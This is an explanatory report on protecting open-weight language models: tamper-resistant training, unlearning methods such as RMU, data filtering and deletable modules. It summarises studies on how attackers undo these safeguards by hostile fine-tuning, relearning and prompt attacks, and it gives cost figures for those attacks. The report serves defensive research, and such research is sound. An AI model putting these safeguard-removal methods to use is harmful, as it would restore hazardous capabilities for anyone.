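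The same paper proves that this protection can't be secure. An attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by making the model larger, and the computation needed grows only in proportion to the model's size. On a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took a model about four times as large, and undoing 10 million took one about ten times as large. A hundredfold increase in the multiplier therefore required a model less than three times as large. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Under standard assumptions, the proof covers any method that slows fine-tuning in this way, including improved versions of SpecDef.

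SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Many people choose open weights because they want to adapt a model to their own work, so few developers are likely to accept this restriction. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might slow training only on certain kinds of data. For now, they recommend such methods against accidents and unskilled attackers, and say the methods wouldn't stop a state developing weapons.

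### What a higher cost buys

Casper and colleagues argue that each imperfect method of protection reduces harm somewhat and that several together could reduce it substantially. The case for such methods is strongest when users might remove safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't trying to remove the refusals, so even modest resistance may preserve them. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a method called CRL lowered average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, but it did almost nothing against deliberate attacks.

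Deliberate attacks are hard to defend against because only one person has to pay for an attack, and everyone can then share the result. Suppose tamper resistance made Lermen's $200 job a thousand times as expensive. Spread over 13 million downloads, that $200,000 comes to about 1.5 cents each. Still, somebody has to pay it up front, and few hobbyists would spend that much on a model they meant to give away. A cost that high might delay a public altered copy by months, which could help defenders a great deal if they used the time. No published defense raises the cost by nearly that much. If cost rises in proportion to the number of steps, TAR's three- to sevenfold increase would turn $200 into at most $1,400.

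A developer could also release only part of a model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers, or tie the model to particular secure hardware. Casper and colleagues discuss both options, which resemble the servers and dongles that made copy protection work for software. Users couldn't run the whole model independently, so it wouldn't be open-weight in the usual sense. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody has worked out how much harder this gets in large ones. Splitting a model also makes it slower, because the two parts must constantly exchange data.

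Developers seem to have made little use of the research so far. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most-downloaded model family of 2025 from each of ten organisations. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss report described testing the model under hostile fine-tuning. Some developers may do such work without publishing it, but developers have little commercial reason to do it.

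The survey also finds that researchers lack a common way to measure tamper resistance. Some count training steps, while others measure tokens, computing or human effort, and a safeguard that does well on one measure may do badly on another. Most tests cover only fine-tuning, though a model can be altered in other ways. Even thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would be a more serious obstacle. It clearly isn't for an attacker who wants to remove refusals, since that takes only a handful of examples, but it might be for one trying to teach a model hazardous knowledge that it really lacks.

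## Unlearning

An attacker can remove a model's refusals with a handful of examples because the weights still contain the knowledge the model refuses to share. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from the trained model. If it succeeds, anyone who wants the capability back has to train the model on hazardous material again. If it only hides the knowledge, training on harmless data may be enough to bring it back.

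### What researchers measure

An unlearned model should do badly on hazardous questions and as well as before on everything else. The most widely used set of hazardous questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which covers biology, computer security and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) counts 3,668 in the public set.

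Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so the questions cover material that leads up to it, lies close to it or forms one component of it. The team also held back 122 biology questions that experts thought too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the private ones.

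A low score should be more informative than a high one if the model really lacks the knowledge being tested. A model without that knowledge probably can't help with a weapon, but a model that answers the questions correctly may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

For general ability, most researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

### How RMU works

The best-known method for hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which grew out of the WMDP project. The developer collects hazardous text, such as research papers on dangerous pathogens, and ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of activations for every token, which the later layers work from. RMU retrains a few of the lower layers so that these lists become useless on hazardous text and stay the same on ordinary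 text. It does this by reducing

L(θ) = average over hazardous text of ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖M_θ(t) − M_ref(t)‖².

M_θ(t) is the list of activations for token t in the model being retrained, and M_ref(t) is the same list in the original model. The direction u is chosen at random once, at the start, and c sets how far training pushes activations along it. The first term is small when every hazardous token produces the same meaningless list, c·u. The second is small when ordinary tokens produce the same activations as in the original model. The number α sets how much weight to give to preserving ordinary behaviour.

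Suppose each list has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations of (3, 1) adds (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 58 to the first term, and training pushes those activations towards the target. An ordinary token that has drifted from (2, 5) to (2.1, 4.9) adds 0.02 to the second term, which α, set to 100, multiplies to 2. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), RMU can work well when c is larger than the normal size of the activations on hazardous text. In this example that size is about 3.2, so a c of 10 is ample.

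RMU passes the standard test. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the open-weight model Zephyr-7B with and without RMU. RMU lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, and its MMLU score only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

That average hides losses in some subjects. When Li, Pan and colleagues tested CUT, an early form of the method, scores held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

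Łucki and colleagues also found that once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, RMU distorts the activations of every later token and the model writes gibberish. A model that had never learned virology would more likely give a fluent wrong answer. RMU retraining changes only a few layers, so facts stored in the others may well survive.

### Hidden or erased

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of erasing a fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really erases the date, nobody could tell from the final weights which world the model came from. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, the mutual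 information between the unlearned weights and the answer must be zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to estimate it. They made a model unlearn a set of largely unrelated facts that it knew, such as the years of 20th-century events. Then they retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help much in guessing the date of another, so if the model also recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, it must still have contained them.

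They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's score after retraining ÷ original model's score after the same retraining.

For facts the model had learned in pre-training, Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88 percent for all three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 65 percent, a model that had lost all the facts would still score about 25 percent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of nearly 40 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 57 percent, or four fifths of the original model's margin over guessing. Deeb and Roger could still recover the dates the model was meant to forget even when they applied RMU so strongly that its score on material it was meant to keep fell to 25 percent.

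Deeb and Roger got a different result with one set of facts, the random birthdays of invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn. Recovery rates were below 35 percent for two of the three methods, but still high for RMU. Facts added late may be stored more superficially, which would make them easier to remove. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts like these, which probably overstates how well the methods would work on knowledge from pre-training, such as virology.

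The experiment can show that a model still has knowledge but can't prove that the knowledge is gone, because if a method hid each fact separately, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The experiment also works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger say it can't test whether a model has unlearned a skill such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the rest.

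Łucki and colleagues compared unlearning with refusal training. They trained one copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous questions and another to unlearn the hazardous material with NPO, a general-purpose method that makes the model less likely to produce unwanted text. They tested both copies and the RMU model, grading each on the answer it gave the highest probability, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for missing knowledge.

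| Biology score on WMDP (original model: 64.4%) | Refusal training | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the safeguard | 27.9% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 57.0% | 61.6% | 52.7% |
| With an attack through the prompt alone | 49.0% | 53.9% | 46.0% |
| General knowledge with the safeguard (original: 58.1%) | 49.7% | 57.1% | 52.1% |

Training on ten examples that contained no hazardous material reversed about 92 percent of the effect of RMU, the leading unlearning method, compared with 80 percent for refusal training and 66 percent for NPO. However, NPO also lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points. Training on 1,000 unrelated examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

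These multiple-choice scores somewhat overstate what an attacker would gain. Under the prompt attack, the RMU model could sometimes hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prompts that raised the score most didn't always restore fluency.

The first tests of RMU had looked much more reassuring. Li, Pan and colleagues tried to read the forgotten answers directly from the model's activations and did little better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on two questions, which succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps but still failed against the unlearned one after 2,500. They took this as evidence that RMU did more than mask the information. Łucki and colleagues also found little in the activations, but they recovered the knowledge by other means. RMU fills the activations with noise, so reading them doesn't show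 whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Attacks designed for other safeguards failed for similar reasons until Łucki and colleagues adapted them to RMU.

### Seven of nine methods, at one setting

Later methods aimed to resist relearning, and some appeared to. In a February 2026 test, Rosati and colleagues retrained nine unlearned or protected versions of the same Llama model, including one protected by TAR, a tamper-resistant training method. They tried five learning rates, which determine how much each training step changes the weights.

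At the lowest rate, seven of the nine models, including RMU's, still scored below the 60 percent target on WMDP's biology questions when the test ended after 510 steps. At each of the three highest rates, all nine reached the target within about 90 steps. Like TAR, other methods therefore looked strong at one setting and weak at higher ones.

At the four higher rates, the RMU model needed between 23 and 40 steps, only about ten more than the original Llama model did.

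This test separates hidden knowledge from erased knowledge less cleanly than Deeb and Roger's does. The untouched model also had to improve, from 48 percent to 60, so the training taught it something, even if only how to handle the questions. But an attacker doesn't care whether the model remembers or relearns, so the number of training steps matters more for a safeguard on public weights.

### Aiming at minor components

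Two proposals from 2026 try to explain why relearning is so easy and to prevent it. One, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026), examined which parts of a model's activations change during unlearning. Across many texts, activations vary mostly along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along many others, the minor components. The paper found that unlearning mainly shifts the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90 percent of that shift.

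Under simplifying assumptions, they derive how much of the change along component k an attacker reverses in T steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−b × σ_k² × T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that component and b is a constant. If some amount of retraining reverses 90 percent of the change along a dominant component, the same retraining reverses only about 2 percent along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components from the calculation before it measures how well unlearning is going, which pushes the changes into the minor ones.

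They tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains a model on 80 percent of the questions and scores it on the rest. The table gives some of the biology results for Llama-3.1-8B. MLP Breaking is an alternative to RMU that disrupts the parts of each layer thought to store facts. CIR, a 2025 technique, filters dominant components out of each training update.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
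|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The best combination scored 26.4 percent after retraining, barely above guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. If this result holds up, it is the strongest published evidence in this group of studies that unlearning can do more than hide facts. Most of the improvement came from CIR, the older technique, which lowered the score after retraining from 58.8 to 29.7 percent. Adding MCU lowered it by another three points, but MCU by itself hardly helped. In computer security, the best combination scored 31.6 percent, so a little more knowledge seems to have survived there.

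Xiao and colleagues found similar benefits on two other models of about the same size. They didn't test whether jailbreaks could recover the knowledge, and they acknowledge that their theory relies on a linear approximation. Rosati and colleagues' comparison included neither CIR nor MCU. TAR did much better in its developers' tests than in later ones, so an outside test that searches a wide range of settings would be stronger evidence than another good result from the same team.

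### Sealing the path to new knowledge

Deeb and Roger's test measures whether old facts come back, but not how hard it would be to teach them again from a textbook, which is what a determined attacker would do next. Li, Wang and colleagues took up that problem in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026). They aim to prepare a model before release so that it resists learning a forbidden subject, whether or not it had ever learned that subject before.

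In one experiment, ordinary unlearning reduced how much material a user could extract from a model at release, but it didn't stop the model from learning afterward. Researchers took a small model that had never seen a set of facts about fictional authors and applied several unlearning methods to it, using some of the facts. They then trained each resulting version on other facts about the same authors. The extraction score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.03 to 0.26 for the RMU version and from 0.11 to 0.33 for the NPO version.

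Fine-tuning sends a signal, the gradient, backwards through the network to show how each weight should change. Many units output almost nothing when their input is well below zero, and they then pass back almost no gradient. The method briefly trains a copy of the model on forbidden material to find which units learning relies on. In the original model, it then pushes those units' inputs far below zero on forbidden text, while training the model to behave normally on everything else.

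Choosing the right units only partly solves the problem. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers blocked learning completely in the 10 percent of units that had responded most to the trial run, and the model still learned roughly three quarters as much as before. The finished method resisted later training better than existing unlearning methods on WMDP and on the fictional authors, across several families of models. Rosati and colleagues quickly undid many of those existing methods, so outperforming them is a fairly modest achievement. It isn't clear whether their proof about methods that slow fine-tuning applies to this method.

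### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a more robust approach, though it takes a lot of compute. They first tested how well unlearning could work under ideal conditions. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave practically the same outputs. No unlearning method could produce better behaviour, because the oracle had never learned Korean. Yet when they retrained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned it far faster than the oracle, which showed that its weights still held Korean that its outputs hadn't revealed.

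They also trained a new model with random weights to imitate the same oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. The new model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it can't pick up knowledge that the old model has but that doesn't appear in them.

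A real developer has no oracle, so the researchers used ordinary unlearning methods instead. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh model. They did the same with arithmetic, removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. In both settings, the fresh model resisted relearning much better than the unlearned one, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained without the unwanted material.

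Distillation depends on the unwanted skill being suppressed well in the teacher first. On arithmetic, RMU cut the unwanted skill to 6.8 percent but left only 62 percent of the wanted one, while another method left 1.3 and 80 percent. Distillation worked less well after RMU. A teacher can also pass on more than its developer intends through permitted answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found. Knowledge of pathogens probably affects many harmless answers about biology, whereas Korean rarely appears in English answers.

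Training a new model from scratch is costly, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ_new = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to discard. (This α has nothing to do with the one in RMU.) They then distil the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy until it performs nearly as well as before. At α = 0 nothing changes and the hidden knowledge survives. At α = 1 nothing of the old weights remains. Resistance to relearning rose with α, and so did the computing needed for the repair.

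At its strongest setting, this method matched retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. The developer would save more on sorting data, because the method needs labels for only about 0.01 percent of the training text.

Those figures come from models with about 100 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest ones. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used a model with 2 billion weights and a milder setting, with weaker results. The damaged and repaired model resisted relearning better than ordinary unlearning did, but its general-knowledge score was 4.88 percent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original training data.

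Stronger unlearning methods keep less of the original model. RMU adjusts a few layers of an existing model, which takes very little compute, but someone else can reverse the adjustment just as easily. Distillation into a new model leaves no adjustment to reverse, because the developer has in effect built a second model that learned from the first and never learned the hazardous material directly. A company that already planned to distil its model can get this protection with little extra work by unlearning first, but one that wants to keep its largest model would have to do most of another training run.

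### What unlearning adds

Users of a hosted model can't retrain its weights, so they can't carry out most of the attacks in this section. Unlearning then adds a layer of protection to refusals and classifiers, but it may not stop what they miss. Prompts can evidently still draw out hidden knowledge, as they can from a model trained to refuse. Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge through the prompt alone, though they needed access to the weights to work out what to write. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people writing jailbreaks by hand got past RMU after many automated attacks had failed.

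Unlearning may be more useful where the host sells fine-tuning. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that a provider could run unlearning on each customer's fine-tuned model before deploying it, which would also deal with hazardous material the customer had added. They also suggest giving the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the original. Unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two versions would contain different knowledge, so a virologist who needed what had been removed would have to apply for access to the original. A thief who reached the company's servers could still steal it.

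The evidence is especially limited for computer security. The danger from current models comes from their skill at finding and exploiting flaws, but WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test what a model knows about hacking. Deeb and Roger's test can't be applied to skills either. Most of the models in these studies also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

For a model with public weights, the unlearning methods that outsiders have tested add very little protection against anyone willing to retrain it. They stop people who use the model as released, but only until somebody publishes a restored copy. Casper and colleagues observe that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. CIR and MCU would have to survive independent attacks before a developer could rely on them as exceptions. Distillation offers better protection because an attacker would have to supply the hazardous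 knowledge instead of uncovering it. That would stop many people who could retrain a model on ten harmless examples, but not someone who already has the papers containing that knowledge.

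## Leaving hazardous material out of training

Data filtering is a simpler way than distillation to keep hazardous material from a model, but a developer has to do it before the most expensive stage of building the model. Casper and colleagues point out that mistakes may show up only at the end of a long training run, when the only remedy is to start again.

### How a filter chooses what to drop

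A training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, is the fullest public account of how to filter one. They tried to keep a model from learning the biology behind the WMDP questions, which are a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons.

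The researchers started with 15,231 research papers that the WMDP team had classed as hazardous in this sense. A language model picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and the researchers kept the 6,178 terms most closely tied to the hazardous papers. A simple program then searched every document for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents went directly into the training set. A classifier estimated the probability that each of the remaining documents was hazardous. This classifier was a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The researchers dropped any document with an estimated probability above about 1 percent.

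As with the two-stage classifiers on hosted models, running a simple check on everything reduces the computing needed for the careful check. The most compute-intensive version of the filter needed 0.83 percent of the computing used to train the model, and it ran in about a day and a half on 80 chips.

The larger drawback is lost text. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document the word search flags, which was 8.42 percent of roughly 410 million, or about 35 million. Most of them were probably harmless. When the researchers set the classifier to drop only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, it removed 0.94 percent of all documents, about one in nine of those flagged. The word list included "inactivated vaccine" and "coronaviruses", so it must have flagged a lot of ordinary medical text.

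Some hazardous text also gets through. In tests on labelled documents, the word list caught about 98 percent of the hazardous ones. If it did as well on web pages, and 0.94 percent of the pages really were hazardous, roughly 77,000 hazardous documents would have stayed in the training data. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters.

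### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used the same design and the same amount of text (550 billion tokens) for each model, but filtered the text differently.

They also had to fix the test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, and three other models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone. The researchers used only the other 868 questions and added a harder format in which the model rates each possible answer separately, so it can't compare them. Random guessing scores about 25 percent in both formats.

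| | Unfiltered | Word list only | Word list, with the classifier added for the last tenth of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed about half of the model's margin over guessing in the first format and nearly all of it in the second, with little effect on general ability. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to remove, though. The models were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped adding training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the full set of WMDP biology questions and spent the rest of their budget on filtering.

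### Seventeen hours of hostile fine-tuning

To test tamper resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 hazardous papers, or about 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted tampering better than the alternatives, including circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

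Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

The protection is modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be the greater obstacle for attackers, since dangerous papers may be much harder to collect than the fairly harmless ones in their test.

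They also tried training models on false biology, but this failed. The false documents slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a hazardous paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

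How much this weakness matters depends on what the user can already find. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model helps them less than if it could answer from its training. It may still explain the paper, and with a search tool it could find the paper for a user who didn't know where to look. On a hosted model, the weakness can also be useful, because a developer could filter the model for everyone and connect only vetted biologists to a database of the missing material.

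### Ignorant models can be quick learners

Deeb and Roger defined erasure as zero mutual information, meaning that the weights contain no information about the answer. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that zero information does not, by itself, guarantee anything about how many training steps an attacker will need, so a model without the information may still acquire it quickly.

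A very small model is enough to show it. The model has a single weight, a, and multiplies its input x by that weight. The input is always 1 or −1, and the correct answer is x itself. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs 0 whatever the input, and nobody can learn anything about the answers from it. Its error on any example is

½(a − 1)².

At a = 0 the slope of this error is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly. The model started with none of this knowledge, but one step was enough because everything else it needed was already in place. A model trained on most of ordinary biology may also need little further training to learn the hazardous parts.

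The proof covers only the guarantee, so Rosati and colleagues also tested what happens in practice. They took two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the most strictly filtered, and trained each for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions, holding back 100 questions for a final test. In some runs they first changed the weights in a way that takes little compute and affects how fast the model learns without changing its answers.

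| Model | Score on the training questions | Score on the 100 new questions | Typical steps to 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the filtered model's ten-point disadvantage disappeared. After the opposite change, the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one, although no data had been removed from its training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were written down, and that filtering may provide little or no such resistance.

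That claim goes further than their evidence. They ran each condition three times, varying only the order of the questions, and stopped after 293 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran 10,000 steps on a different kind of material. On new questions, which are a better test of what a model has learned, the change closed only about three fifths of the gap. The remaining six-point gap is too small to interpret, since a score on 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

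The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model, although they argue that a guarantee must hold for the fastest-learning version of a model. If the unfiltered model can be sped up too, it might regain some or all of its lead. They also used the full WMDP set, including questions that a model can answer by spotting patterns. The filtered model's 45.3 percent on new questions is about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer, so some of the learning in these runs may have been of such patterns rather than the subject matter.

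Their result still undermines the figure of 10,000 steps. If a change that takes almost no resources can alter that figure, it depends on more than what the model knows, and a developer can't offer it as a guarantee. The result also weakens the common inference that the knowledge must have been hidden in any model that relearns it quickly. Rosati and colleagues are more measured and say that the result limits what developers can certify but doesn't bear on whether filtering is useful.

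### Removing the hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Deep Ignorance* removed knowledge of a specialist subject, whereas the Chinese developer Moonshot reported in October 2026 that it had tried to hold back a skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of its open-weight model Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as that training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks among its reinforcement-learning exercises.

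Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim as not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot then compared the released model with one trained on the security data. On each task, the models had three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working exploit. The released model succeeded on 81.0 percent of tasks and the comparison model on 90.5 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the older Kimi K3's score as 33 percent.

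Further training had therefore added 57.5 points, and removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. That fraction somewhat understates the effect, because the last few points on any test are the hardest to gain, and the share of failed tasks doubled. In log-odds, which account for this, the reduction was about 27 percent, so most of the skill survived by either measure.

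Maier is right to value the comparison, since developers rarely publish results with and without a safeguard, but Moonshot ran the test itself. The comparison also doesn't test filtering from the start, because Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its original pre-training presumably remained.

Even with a better filter, hacking skills would be harder to keep out of a model than dangerous knowledge of biology. A specialist fact, such as which mutation changed how a virus spreads, appears in few documents, and a model trained without them has little else from which to work it out. Exploiting a software flaw draws on reading unfamiliar code, following how a program uses memory and testing guesses until one works. Every programming task teaches some of these skills, so a developer can't leave them out without making the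 model a bad programmer. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a model rewarded for finding why a program crashes is practising much of what an attacker does.

Kimi K3 complicates this explanation. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that UK and US government testers found it performed well below the leading models at developing exploits. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught K3 to program but not to attack.

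If that is right, the missing examples held the skill back for one model generation. But the suggestion depends on the unproven accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's model, and K3.1 Pro reached 81 percent even without the security data. Leaving out hacking material may delay the skill until the model programs well enough to work out what was left out. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

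Filtering has a mixed record in other areas too. Casper and colleagues report that a team at Anthropic also greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, but that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective and that filtering for very narrow scientific topics didn't produce durable safeguards. Filtering out toxic language hasn't reliably made models harder to push into using it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but fails for tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which don't require specific knowledge.

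### Knowledge in a part that can be deleted

A filter must keep or remove each document, and every mistake either loses useful text or lets the model learn something hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, proposes a way to reduce the effect of those mistakes. The developer trains the model on everything but steers the hazardous knowledge into a small part of the network, then deletes that part.

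The method divides the weights into a large part to keep (θ_keep) and a small part to delete (θ_delete), and treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Clearly hazardous | The whole network reads it, but only θ_delete changes |
| Clearly harmless | θ_delete is switched off, and only θ_keep changes |
| Uncertain | The whole network reads it, and both parts change |

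At the end they set θ_delete to zero. Because the model has practised on harmless text without that part, it still works.

Training hazardous knowledge into a separate set of weights, θ_delete, and then deleting them can work better than filtering the training data, because the whole model learns from any hazardous document a filter misses. With separate weights, θ_delete already specialises in the subject, so it absorbs much of what the model would learn from a missed document, and the developer removes that knowledge by deleting those weights. In small models with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the missed material leaked into the remaining weights, θ_keep, as model size increased.

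Shilov and colleagues tested the method by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on the English Wikipedia. When models retained the same amount of other knowledge, the method removed more biology than filtering did, even when the filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. To relearn biology, the model treated with RMU, the unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models needed 85 to 92 million and the model with part of its weights deleted needed 92 million, so deletion resisted relearning about as well as filtering. The deletion method made training about 6 percent less efficient, which would be expensive for a leading developer.

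*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. The team, mostly from AE Studio with co-authors at Anthropic, gave a model with 800 million weights separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching off a module removes its subject and leaves the others. One training run can therefore provide a general model and four specialised versions, whereas filtering would require training five separate models.

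They score each model by its compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match this one ÷ the ordinary model's full training.

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as a fully trained ordinary model, and 0 means it has learned nothing. In a preliminary test on children's stories, one kind of story scored 0.99 with its module switched on. Another kind scored 0.61 with its module off, compared with 0.65 after filtering. The model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model about three fifths of the way through training, so "removed" is a relative term. General reading and writing ability evidently accounts for much of how well a model predicts text on any subject.

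In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, filtering and switching off modules both removed more of the target subject's knowledge from the larger models, while the effect on everything else stayed small. That is encouraging for developers of much larger models, though Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is 560 times the size of the largest model tested.

These results provide little evidence about hacking as a skill, because the researchers trained the computer security module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into anything. Their relearning test was also mild. It used about half a million tokens per subject, about 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

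*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. The method trains chosen experts on hazardous text and makes the model handle ordinary text without those experts, so a developer can later remove them. It freezes the shared parts of the network during this training, so hazardous knowledge already stored there might remain.

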